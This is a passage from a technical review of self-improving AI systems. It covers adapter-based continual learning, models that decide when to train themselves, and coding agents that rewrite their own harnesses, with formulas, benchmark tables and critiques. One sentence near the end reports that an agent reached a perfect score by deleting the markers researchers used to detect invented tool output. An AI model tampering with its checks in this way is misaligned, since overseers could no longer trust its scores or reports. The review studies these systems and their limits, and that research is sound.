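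Transformer², which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, selects and composes, but with something smaller than a low-rank adapter. Any weight matrix equals a product *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, in which *U* and *V* only rotate or reflect vectors, and the singular values in Σ set how strongly the matrix stretches its input in each direction. For each kind of task, training produces a vector *z* that rescales the singular values:

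*W*′ = *U*Σ diag(*z*)*V*ᵀ

For the matrix above, *z* has 4,096 entries, a sixteenth the size of the rank-8 adapter. The model processes each prompt twice. In the first pass, it identifies the kind of task. The system then picks one vector or mixes several, and the model uses the rescaled matrices to produce the answer in the second pass. The set of vectors does not grow during use. Kumaresan (2026), in *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures*, attributes the gains of Transformer² to the way it combines its modules.

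Lu and Kankanhalli (2026) reviewed earlier work on adapter libraries in *Agentic-TTT* and found that most of it assumes a set of adapters fixed before the model is deployed. Systems that add modules later usually do so at human-defined task boundaries or when a fixed rule triggers the addition.

### How researchers measure forgetting

The main reason to add an adapter is that training the same weights on a new task can ruin what they learned before. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents*, show how severe this can be. They trained a model with about four billion weights on mathematics, then on science questions, then on programming, and tested it on all three after each stage. Ordinary training, which updates every weight, produced these accuracies:

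| Last trained on | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 30.4% | 88.2% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | 57.2% | 84.2% | 32.8% |
| Science | 29.6% | 86.0% | 15.0% |
| Code | 12.8% | 27.2% | 63.2% |

Backward transfer is the average change in score on earlier tasks from the end of training on each task to the end of the sequence. Mathematics fell by 44.4 points and science by 58.8, so backward transfer was −51.6 points. A related measure, forgetting, is the drop from the best earlier score on each task. Forward transfer is the average difference from the original model's score on each later task, measured just before the model trains on that task. Science was 4 points below the original model and code 57 points below, so forward transfer was −30.5 points. After three rounds of training, the model scored worse than the original on every subject, including the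 one it had just trained on.

Yu and colleagues' system, MoLEM, freezes the original model and, for each subject, adds a new group of experts with its own router. The experts are adapters that generate extra vectors, which the system inserts into the model's internal state at points such as commas and full stops. Once a stage ends, its experts no longer change.

To choose a group for each prompt, the system trains an autoencoder for each subject. This is a small network that learns to reproduce the model's internal representation of prompts from that subject. A large reconstruction error means that the prompt looks unlike those the autoencoder was trained on. The group whose autoencoder has the smallest error handles the prompt, but if every error exceeds its threshold, the original model answers alone.

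MoLEM finished at 59.2% in mathematics, 88.4% in science and 74.2% in code, with no measured forgetting. The design nearly guarantees this, because later training cannot change earlier experts and an old score could fall only through a wrong choice of group. When the researchers made all three stages share one group of experts, the final average fell from 73.9% to 51.8%. MoLEM's average was 10.4 points above the original model's, but nearly all of the gain came from mathematics, as science rose by only 0.2 points and code by 2.2. The three subjects formed clearly separate clusters in the model's internal representations, so choosing a group may be harder in ordinary use, where topics overlap.

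### Separate and shared experts

Complete separation has a cost, because an expert for one task cannot benefit from training on a similar one. Kang and colleagues' system, MoE-CL, gives each task its own adapter and adds a shared adapter that keeps learning throughout. If *z*ₜ is the output of the task's own expert and *z*ₛ that of the shared one, the layer produces

*z* = β*ₛz*ₛ + β*ₜz*ₜ

where a small gating network sets the two weights for each input.

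To keep the shared expert general, the researchers train a discriminator, a classifier that predicts the task from the shared expert's output. The loss, which training reduces, is the error on the task minus 0.1 times the discriminator's error. The shared expert therefore reduces the loss by making the tasks hard to tell apart, and knowledge specific to one task has to go into that task's own expert. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the discriminator.

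The MoE-CL experiments used Llama 2 as the base model and four public text-classification tasks, learned in sequence and repeated in three orders. MoE-CL averaged 80.5%, against 78.2% for the strongest competing method and 76.6% for separate adapters that shared nothing. A single adapter trained on the four tasks in turn scored about 27%. Results varied with the order of the tasks, and in one of the three orders MoE-CL only tied with the strongest competing method.

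A second benchmark contained 229,442 content-review samples from three businesses of the technology company Tencent. The model had to classify each item as compliant or not. MoE-CL reached an overall accuracy of 63.4%, and the single adapter trained in sequence came second with 60.7%. These tasks resembled one another, so sharing every weight did much less harm than on the first benchmark. MoE-CL lost slightly more on earlier tasks than the single adapter did, with backward transfer of −3.5 points against −3.0.

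Kang and colleagues also compared MoE-CL with Tencent's production system on the company's video platform. They measured the stripping rate, the share of items that a model classifies confidently enough to skip human review. MoE-CL raised it from 13.5% to 28.8%, or by 15.3 percentage points, and by 3.2 points on a social platform. The abstract presents the 15.3-point increase as a 15.3% cut in review costs in a real-world test, but the test was offline. If cost is proportional to the number of items that people review, the saving would be closer to 18%, because that share falls from 86.5% to 71.2%. The comparison also gives no error rate for the items that skipped review, which is a more serious problem because an overconfident model would also have a high stripping rate.

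In both MoLEM and MoE-CL, the program adds an expert module after people decide that a new task has begun and supply its labelled data. The experiments show that separate modules protect old skills, but they do not test whether a system can recognise when it needs another module.

### A rule for adding and removing experts

*DIMoE-Adapters* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible rule, adjusting the number of experts during training. The underlying model is CLIP, which classifies images by matching them with written descriptions. CLIP is not an agent because it takes no actions, but the experts are ordinary low-rank adapters.

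The system learns eleven image collections in turn. For each one, it freezes all earlier experts and routers, then creates a new router and some candidate experts. The new router can still use the old experts. During part of the training, the system checks the candidates at regular intervals and may copy or delete some of them.

The checks use gradients. The gradient *g* of an expert records how the error would respond to a small change in each of its weights, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. Over the last *n* training steps, the program computes the expert's contribution *I* and its instability *V*:

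*I* = (‖*g*₁‖ + … + ‖*g*ₙ‖) / *n*

*V* = (‖*g*₁‖² + … + ‖*g*ₙ‖²) / *n* − ‖(*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*‖²

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of the gradient. If every batch of images pulls the weights equally hard in the same direction, *V* is zero. If half the batches pull one way and half the opposite way, the gradients cancel in the second term and *V* is large. High instability therefore suggests that one expert is serving conflicting demands.

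The program compares both quantities with their own running averages, *H*_I and *H*_V. Each update of an average keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the current one. With *f* for how often the router activates the expert, the rules are:

- **Add an expert** if *f* × *V*/*H*_V > 0.95.
- **Remove an expert** if *f* < 0.05 and *I*/*H*_I < 0.95.

An expert with *f* = 0.6 thus triggers growth once its instability reaches about 1.6 times its usual level. The model removes an expert with *f* = 0.03 if its contribution falls to 90% of its usual level. A new expert starts as a copy of the overloaded one plus a little random noise, so it keeps what that expert has learned and can then specialise.

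After training on all eleven collections, the system averaged 89.0%. MoE-Adapters, a comparable system with a fixed number of experts, reached 85.0%. Tuning a separate copy of CLIP for each collection, which is a practical ceiling, gave 89.2%. The system also kept CLIP's original abilities, averaging 69.3% on collections it had not yet trained on, against 68.9% for MoE-Adapters. It used a third fewer trainable weights.

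Qin and colleagues then switched off parts of the rule. Without growth or pruning, the final average was 85.6%. Pruning alone raised it to 86.6%, growth alone raised it to 87.3%, and the two together added 3.4 points. Routing made a much larger difference. Without growth or pruning, giving each task its own router instead of sharing one across all tasks raised the average from 68.0% to 85.6%. The thresholds of 0.95 and 0.05 also scored best on the same benchmark, so some of the gain from growth may come from tuning.

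### An evolutionary cycle that lowered performance

Kumaresan tested a more ambitious design that can replace weak adapters with new ones. The system kept 16 adapters and used four at a time. About every 1,000 training steps, it scored the adapters on held-out text and could remove the weakest. Before removing an adapter, it blended 20% of that adapter's weights into a similar one. It then filled the empty slot with a new adapter, typically a mutated copy of a strong one. The base model, the number of slots and the rules of this cycle stayed fixed.

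The full system also had a new router, so a comparison with the original system could not show which change had helped. Kumaresan therefore trained versions with different combinations of the parts, three times each. The score was perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. These are the averages over the three runs:

| | No birth-and-death cycle | With the cycle |
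|---|---|---|
| Original router | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| New router | 12.8 | 13.1 |

The versions with the new router also scored the adapters separately on each kind of text, but this had no measurable effect. The new router lowered perplexity by about 4%, and the evolution cycle raised it by about 3%. The best version used the new router without the evolution cycle. The complete system was slightly better than the original, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

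The original router gave the adapters probabilities that had to add up to 1, so one adapter could gain only at the expense of others. It ended up choosing the same four adapters for biology, code, science and general text, and the other twelve went unused. The new router scores each adapter independently and guarantees each a minimum score, initially 5%. It also becomes selective only gradually, so that more adapters can learn before it favours some of them. Its input is now the output of the frozen model's last layer, which carries more information about the subject than the average of the raw token vectors used before. The experiment did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

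It is also unclear why the cycle hurts performance. In one run that Kumaresan examined in detail, 9 of the 22 adapters removed were at most 1,001 steps old, which suggests that new adapters had too little time to become useful. Turning off weight blending made perplexity 3.2% worse in one run, 1.7% better in another and barely changed it in the third.

Kumaresan also built an artificial task with a vocabulary of 128 tokens to find conditions in which evolutionary search does help. When the adapters were already specialised and only the router had to learn, random search closed 56% of the gap between a random router and a perfect one, while ordinary gradient training closed 0.2%. Gradients carry no information about adapters that the router skips, but random search sometimes tries them. When the adapters had to learn at the same time as the router, evolutionary search helped slightly at best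 and often undid progress.

The main experiment was small. Its model had about 150 million weights, roughly a sixtieth as many as the coding agent described earlier. With only three runs per version, the evidence that the cycle does harm is close to the usual threshold of significance. The experiment also tested only one set of rules for birth and death, and other rules might do better. Its result does not contradict Qin and colleagues' because their program added capacity when a new task arrived and never deleted experts from earlier tasks, while Kumaresan's replaced adapters in a population of fixed size. In both studies, however, better routing improved performance more than changing the set of adapters did.

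### A model that decides when to train

In Agentic-TTT, which Lu and Kankanhalli published in October 2026, the language model decides whether to create an adapter. "TTT" stands for test-time training, which means updating weights while the model is in use. The model receives a stream of questions and documents and can take up to six steps for each one. It can file the current material in a pool, train an adapter on a pool, load a stored adapter or give its final answer. It writes out its reasoning before each step, and a fixed harness carries the step out.

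The model can choose among five training methods. One, SEAL, has the model write its own training data from a document. Another, TTRL, treats the majority answer to each question as correct and needs at least 16 related questions. No method suits every task. When the system always used SEAL, accuracy rose by 43 points on questions about short passages but fell by 37 points in mathematics.

A separate adapter, called the policy adapter, makes these decisions. Lu and Kankanhalli first trained it to imitate sequences of steps that followed hand-written rules and had proved useful in trials. They then used reinforcement learning. If *U* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *C* is the cost of computation, the reward is

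*R* = (*U* − *U*_direct) − λ(*C* − *C*_direct) − penalty for invalid steps

where "direct" refers to the frozen model answering without any training. By default, training an adapter costs 0.1 and each invalid step costs 0.075. If the model makes one invalid step, trains an adapter and turns a wrong answer into a right one, it earns 1 − 0.1 − 0.075 = 0.825. Training an adapter for a question it would have answered correctly anyway earns −0.1.

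The test was a stream of 176 scored questions from eight areas, including mathematics, programming, medicine and logic. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, started with an empty library of adapters.

| Approach | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer directly, with no training | 25.6% |
| Same instructions, but no policy training | 27.1% |
| Always use TTRL | 33.5% |
| Choose a method by similarity to past examples | 34.7% |
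| Policy after imitation only | 37.5% |
| Policy after imitation and reinforcement learning | 51.0% |
| Reference steps chosen from trial results | 65.0% |

Across three independently trained policies, the system corrected 141 answers that the frozen model got wrong and gave wrong answers to 7 questions that the frozen model got right. It answered 100 questions with adapters it had stored earlier, which helped on 61 and hurt on one. This is good evidence that the stored adapters were useful beyond the questions that had prompted them.

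The benchmark favours training, however. About 65% of its questions are ones that Lu and Kankanhalli deliberately included because some form of training had helped on them in trials. In a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, only 7% met their criterion for a large gain from one of the methods. The document questions also put direct answering at a disadvantage, because the system showed each document once and withheld it during questioning. Under these conditions, the frozen model got 4% of the short-passage questions right. The doubled accuracy therefore shows that the policy can find questions where training helps when they are common, but the gain in ordinary use could be much smaller.

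Two other tests suggest that the policy learned something general about when to train. Policies trained on only some subjects gained about as much on the others. When the researchers raised the penalty on computation, the share of direct answers grew from 12% to 40%, and the model cut back most on compute-heavy methods that brought little benefit. With other base models, the policy raised overall accuracy by 14 to 19 points but sometimes chose training when it should not have. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, lost about 10 points in mathematics.

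The model learned to store material for later mostly by imitation. Reinforcement learning rewarded each answer separately, so it gave no credit for an adapter that would help ten questions later. The adapter libraries used in training also came from the researchers' reference steps, but in use, the library depends on the model's own earlier choices, and a bad adapter could cause repeated errors. People can delete a harmful adapter without affecting the rest because each one is separate, but the model has no step for deleting one itself.

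### Whether a growth rule counts as self-modification

Under Lin and colleagues' definition, a self-evolving agent must decide for itself when and what to change. MoLEM and MoE-CL don't meet this requirement, because a person announces each new task and those announcements determine the number of experts.

DIMoE-Adapters is a borderline case of self-modification. Nobody chooses how many experts each layer keeps, and the number varies with the data. On one image benchmark, the first layer kept an average of 3.9 experts and the last kept 1.5. But two inequalities in a training program that people wrote determine the number, and CLIP has no influence on them. Koch's objection to counting the training program as part of the system applies here too. It also applies to Kumaresan's evolutionary cycle, even though that cycle is described in lifelike terms.

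Agentic-TTT is a stronger case of self-modification because the language model's own output starts the training, picks the method and determines which adapter to use later, and no person approves the individual steps. But the model can only add and replace adapters. It cannot change the five training methods, the reward that shaped its policy or the harness, which is the part that agents such as SICA rewrite. It also normally gets no feedback in use on whether an adapter helped, because real questions come without an answer key. Its policy adapter stays fixed after the policy is trained, so the model may gain new skills without getting better at deciding which skills to acquire.

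## Experiments in which agents rewrite their own code

Some agents, unlike Agentic-TTT, rewrite their harness while the model's weights stay fixed. Coding agents suit this work because a harness is software, so an agent that can fix other people's code can also edit its own. Researchers run the edited agent on a benchmark and compare the scores instead of proving beforehand that the edit will help.

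Early systems differed mainly in what they could edit. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) started with an improver, a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the highest-scoring one. The improver could rewrite only itself. Its results on a fixed task rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024) used a meta agent that stayed fixed while it wrote the main function of new agents, drawing on an archive of earlier designs. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) let an agent rewrite any of its code while running, including the part that does the rewriting. The agent scored 64.2% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 53.4% for the ADAS method, but led by at most 1.5 points on three other benchmarks.

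### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined an agent that edits its own code with an archive of earlier versions. The agent can change its prompts, tools and working procedure, all written in Python. The researchers did not let it change the models' weights, the benchmarks, the archive or the rule for choosing which agent to modify next.

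The first agent was deliberately simple. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running operating system commands and one for viewing, creating and overwriting files. The second tool handled only whole files, so changing one line with it meant rewriting the entire file.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

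*w* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. Suppose the archive holds an agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children, one that solves 40% and has none, and one that solves 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so the system picks the 40% agent about 65% of the time, the 50% agent 24% and the 20% agent 11%. Every agent has some chance of being picked unless it solves every task.

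Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a task that the parent failed. It receives the parent's code, the log of the task, the failed patch, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It is instructed to propose one improvement that would help with any software project and to write it up as an issue. The parent then handles this issue like any other, but edits its own code, and the edited code becomes the child.

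Showing o1 the hidden tests creates a risk that it will pass on the answer to a particular task. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

Testing is expensive, so it happens in stages. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, a child agent first attempts 10 tasks to show that it can still edit code, then 50 more. It attempts another 140 only if it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, a child attempts 10 tasks, then another 50 only if it solves over 40% of the first 10.

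A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the rest. In the SWE-bench run, 51% of the children passed this check.

### What the agent changed about itself

Zhang and colleagues published in full the series of edits that turned the first agent into the best SWE-bench agent. One edit let the agent view a chosen range of lines. Another replaced the command that overwrote files with one that swaps a given piece of text for another and makes no change if the original text is missing or appears more than once. The new harness also summarised older messages and tried again when a conversation grew too long for the model.

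Other edits changed the working procedure. The harness began to reject patches that were empty or touched only test files. Later it made up to three attempts at each task, ran the project's existing tests on each valid patch and kept the patch with the best result. If several tied, it asked a model to choose. Another edit showed the agent its earlier patches and test results before each new attempt.

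The best agent's ancestors from rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

### Gains, ablations and cost

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. A leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, where o3-mini did the tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

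These scores are probably too high because they come from the tasks that guided the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as before, but the best agent scored only 30.7%, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5.

Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments in which parts of the system are removed. One version used the unmodified first agent to make every edit. Another had no archive and always edited its newest working version. A third kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent, much as SICA does.

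| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive of earlier versions contributed most to the improvement. Without it, one bad edit became the starting point for every later one, and the score barely moved. An editing agent that never changed still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, and letting it improve added another 10 or 11. Most of the improvement therefore came from repeated editing and testing rather than from the agent becoming a better editor.

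The comparison has two weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system, which averaged 40.7% over three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The versions ran for the same number of rounds but on different budgets. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs with a fixed editor or no archive cost about $10,000 each. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, compared with $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks using the cheaper o3-mini.

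### Transfer to other models, benchmarks and languages

To find out whether the changes were useful elsewhere, the researchers gave the evolved harnesses different models and different benchmarks, without further editing.

| Harness evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
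| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The harness evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to Polyglot, scoring close to the 30.7% of the agent evolved there, even though no Polyglot tasks were used to evolve it. The harness evolved on Polyglot helped other models much less, adding only about one point with either version of Claude. Zhang and colleagues cite these results too as evidence of general improvement, but it is more likely that much of this harness made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

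In another run, the search used only Python tasks from Polyglot. In languages such as C++, the resulting agent did about as well as one evolved on all the languages, so its edits were not specific to Python.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at producing improved agents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring how well the score used to pick parents correlated with the best score each agent's descendants later reached. For the scores used by SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44 on two benchmarks, so an agent's own score only weakly predicted how good its descendants would be.

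Their alternative pools the results of a whole family. For an agent *a*, the estimate is

tests passed by *a* and all its descendants / tests attempted by *a* and all its descendants

Suppose that the first agent, R, has two children, A and B, that each of these has two children, and that every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

| Agent | Parent | Own result | Own score | Family result | Family score |
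|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | none | 8/20 | 40% | 61/140 | 44% |
| A | R | 12/20 | 60% | 24/60 | 40% |
| A1 | A | 6/20 | 30% | 6/20 | 30% |
| A2 | A | 6/20 | 30% | 6/20 | 30% |
| B | R | 8/20 | 40% | 29/60 | 48% |
| B1 | B | 11/20 | 55% | 11/20 | 55% |
| B2 | B | 10/20 | 50% | 10/20 | 50% |

A search that ranks agents by their individual scores picks A, the best agent in the tree, although both of its children turned out much worse. Ranking by family scores instead puts B1 first and A fifth, below even B, which solved a third fewer tasks than A. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would also penalize A for having two children, but the penalty would be the same if both had been excellent.

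The family score also has the practical advantage of using every member's test results, while a single agent's score is based on only a few tests. For agents without children, such as B1, the two scores are the same and equally uncertain. The Huxley-Gödel Machine accounts for this uncertainty by drawing a random plausible value for each agent, from a wide range if its family has few results and a narrow one if it has many. It then modifies the agent with the highest value. As the budget runs out, the ranges narrow and the choice depends less on chance.

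The new search also separates making agents from testing them. At each step, it either creates one child or runs one agent on one task. It creates a child only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents, with an average of about 15 tests each. At 60 tests per agent, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents. Agents that fail their first few tasks soon stop receiving tests, which leaves more tests for promising ones.

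Wang and colleagues gave all three searches the same first agent and 800 tests. They kept the weights fixed, using GPT-5 to edit the code and GPT-5 mini to do the SWE-bench tasks. From a starting score of 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, although SICA ran into repeated errors and stopped early. The order was the same on Polyglot. The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. Its saving in computing time is clearer. It used 517 processor-hours against 1,231 on SWE-bench, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. Some of that saving comes from running many steps in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

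The family score also correlated more strongly with the best later score. When the researchers removed the results that overlapped most directly with the outcome and gave more weight to agents with more tests, the correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Without that weighting, the SWE-bench correlation was 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44.

A longer search used 8,000 tests and all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark whose tasks people had checked to make sure they were solvable. It raised the agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the same agent improved from 34.8% to 40.1%. This matched SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, which scored 39.6% there with the same model, solving one task fewer.

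Wang and colleagues prove that a system could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it knew the true expected score of the best agent that each candidate would eventually lead to. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget and every edit uses one unit of it. Their actual system only estimates this score, and it does so by averaging over a candidate's family instead of finding the best member. The theorem therefore explains the idea behind the search but does not guarantee its results.

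### Revising an agent without task scores

Benchmark runs make up much of the cost of these searches. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removes them. An agent edits a copy of its own code after reading records of earlier editing sessions, which contain the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and the code changes. The edited agent carries out the next session. It may run local checks on its edits, but the search does not compare its task scores with its predecessor's.

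Two series of agents develop in parallel for ten generations and read each other's latest records. One series is instructed to look for missing abilities, and the other to get better at changing its approach when a plan fails. Each agent can edit all of its own code, but the loop that passes messages between the model and its tools, the choice of model, the spending limits and the recording are outside that code. People refined the written instructions in trial runs by reading the agents' edits, not by testing the agents on benchmarks.

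The design is based on the idea that editing an agent requires the same skills as other programming. In one example, an agent trying to read a long record found that the text had been cut off, so it wrote a search tool that limits its own output. When the final agent later fixed a bug in an unrelated project, it used this tool to find other code that depended on the function it had repaired. Some tools were useful only for editing agents. For example, a reader for session records helped later editing sessions, but the final agents never used it on benchmark tasks.

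The researchers ran one search with GPT-5.6 models and one with DeepSeek V4 models, using the stronger model in each family for editing and the cheaper one for tasks. They then tested the last agent of each series, so benchmark scores did not influence which agent they chose.

| Benchmark | GPT, first agent | GPT, final agents | DeepSeek, first agent | DeepSeek, final agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
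| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | 75.0% | 77.5%, 75.0% | 81.7% | 86.7%, 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | 53.3% | 60.0%, 58.3% | 68.3% | 66.7%, 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 43.8% | 55.1%, 44.9% | 65.2% | 73.0%, 71.9% |

Ten of the twelve final scores are higher than the first agent's, one is the same and one is lower by one task. All three benchmarks are strictly held-out tests. However, most of the gains are only a few tasks, and it is hard to say how reliably the method works with only one search per model family.

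The searches cost $6.52 and $4.03. Two rival methods that tested each new version on ten SWE-bench tasks cost between $7.53 and $12.35 and did about as well on tasks outside that set. But they were weak rivals, because with ten tasks one lucky success raises a version's score by 10 points, which makes the scores a poor basis for choosing between versions.

As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a version in which the first agent made every edit did slightly worse, scoring 1.7 points lower with GPT and 2.9 lower with DeepSeek on SWE-bench Verified. Withholding the records lowered scores by 2.1 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek. With 120 tasks, these differences are too small to establish that either change affects performance.

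SelfSearch began with an agent adapted from the first Darwin Gödel Machine agent, and its agents soon wrote the same two tools, one for viewing a range of lines and one for replacing exact text. Yang and colleagues note that tools like these resemble existing human designs for coding agents. Some of the gains in both experiments therefore came from adding features that the first agent lacked, and a search that starts from a well-designed harness may find fewer improvements.

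### Predicting the effect of a change

Predicting which drafts will fail takes less compute than testing every draft. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a forecasting program to Hyperagents, a system whose meta agent can edit both itself and the agent that does the tasks. The program gives a frozen language model the parent agent's code and results, the proposed edit and the history of earlier edits. For each coding task, the model estimates the probabilities of four outcomes: a correct patch, a wrong patch, no patch or an unfinished run.

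The system adds up the probabilities of a correct patch to predict the child's score, then subtracts *b*, the average amount by which earlier forecasts were too high. The meta agent must revise its draft once if

predicted score − *b* < parent's score

If the forecast is 45% and past forecasts were 10 points too high, the corrected forecast is 35%. If the parent scored 40%, the child is predicted to do worse, so the meta agent revises the draft, with access to the forecast for each task. The system then tests the child regardless of the new forecast, so a wrong forecast can waste effort but can't cause a good edit to be rejected.

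Every five generations, the meta agent may also rewrite the forecasting program. The new version replaces the old one only if it predicts the outcomes of the next five edits more accurately. People fixed the accuracy measure, the revision rule, the tasks and the models' weights in advance.

In one draft, part of a prompt was outside its quotation marks, so the program could not run. The forecast was an 88% chance of unfinished runs on every task. The meta agent repaired the code, and the child solved 11 tasks. An ordinary syntax check would have caught the error with very little computation.

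Xie and colleagues ran each version of the system five times for 40 generations on Polyglot. The first agent solved 16.3% of 166 held-out tasks. The selected agents improved on this by a median of 13.25 percentage points with forecasts and 5.42 without. The runs with forecasts used about 170 million tokens, compared with 49 million for those without. With equal token budgets, the best score found so far, averaged over the run, was 10.9% higher in relative terms with forecasts.

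The contribution of the forecasts themselves is less clear. Without revisions, 5% of children solved at least four of the first ten tasks. The share rose to 35% when the meta agent took a second look at every draft without using forecasts, and to 45% when forecasts determined which drafts to revise. Most of the improvement came with the second look. The 95% interval for the difference in average best score between these two methods ran from −6.5 to 9.3 points, so forecasts may not have improved that score at all.

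### What benchmark runs can show about a harness

When the model's weights are frozen, a reliable difference in score on the same tasks before and after an edit must come from the harness. Results on tasks that were not used to guide the search are good evidence that agents can write better harnesses for themselves, although the gains are usually smaller than on the tasks that were.

The agent must also be unable to tamper with its score. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a side experiment in which an agent achieved a perfect score by deleting the markers that the researchers used to detect invented tool output.

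A higher score does not mean that the model has learned anything. A harness can show the model the right lines of code, give it several attempts and help it choose among them, but the model still has to write a correct patch at least once. If a model had a 20% chance on every task, three independent attempts with a perfect choice among them would solve

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

of the tasks. Real tasks vary in difficulty and the choice is never perfect, so the true gain is smaller. But the example shows how a score can more than double while the model stays exactly as capable as before. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents cost more to run than the first one, so some of the gain reflects extra computation per task.

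New models have raised scores more than new harnesses have. The Darwin Gödel Machine's simple first agent solved 20% of its SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same design solved 40% with GPT-5 mini. A modified version of that agent, used in SelfSearch, started at 75% and 82% with models from 2026. The task sets overlap but differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Over the same three experiments, the average gain from self-editing on SWE-bench Verified fell from 30 points to 17 and then to between 1 and 5. The decline does not prove that harness editing is running out of useful changes, because stronger models leave fewer failures to repair and SelfSearch spent a tiny fraction of the earlier budget.

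A better score on coding tasks also doesn't establish that an agent has become better at improving agents. The weak correlations that Wang and colleagues found are evidence against treating the two as the same skill. The ablations with a fixed editor provide more direct evidence. Results were better when the editor could improve, but the differences were modest and came from very few runs. A cleaner test would give the first agent and the evolved agent the same program to improve, with equal budgets, and compare the programs they produce.

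## Experiments in which the rewriting procedure is also rewritten

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edit their own code, but they cannot change the instructions that o1 follows when it chooses each improvement. In some newer systems, agents can rewrite this part too. To test directly whether rewritten agents are better at improving agents, researchers have also begun giving an old and a new version the same program to improve.

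### Why a fixed meta agent limits improvement

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the design of the meta agent limits what the whole system can become. A meta agent that people wrote to look for better programming tools may keep proposing them even when the agent it modifies has the job of reviewing research papers. A second meta agent could improve the first, but the second would then be fixed, and adding a third to improve it would leave the third fixed.

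The limit matters less for coding agents, because both their tasks and their self-edits require programming skill. Other kinds of work don't have this overlap. In Zhang and colleagues' example, learning to write better poems does not teach an agent to edit its own code.

### One program that contains both agents

A hyperagent is a Python program with two parts, a task agent that performs the given task and a meta agent that edits the program. The meta agent can also rewrite its own code, so its changes can affect how it produces later versions. The search procedure, including the archive of earlier versions, comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

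The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent sends the task to a language model once and returns the reply. Its meta agent can run commands and edit files, and it receives the locations of the code and earlier results, along with the number of rounds left. The meta agent's only written instruction is to modify any part of the code.

A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling, order of steps and number of model calls. People fixed the language models, the tasks, the evaluation, the number of rounds, the time limit for each round and, in the main runs, the rule for choosing which version to modify next. As Liu and colleagues point out, the fact that a meta agent can be edited does not mean that the agent can edit the evaluation or acceptance rules around it.

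### Reviewing papers and designing robot rewards

In the main experiment, the system worked on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent read a machine learning paper and predicted whether a leading conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote a reward function, which the researchers then used to train a simulated four-legged robot by reinforcement learning.

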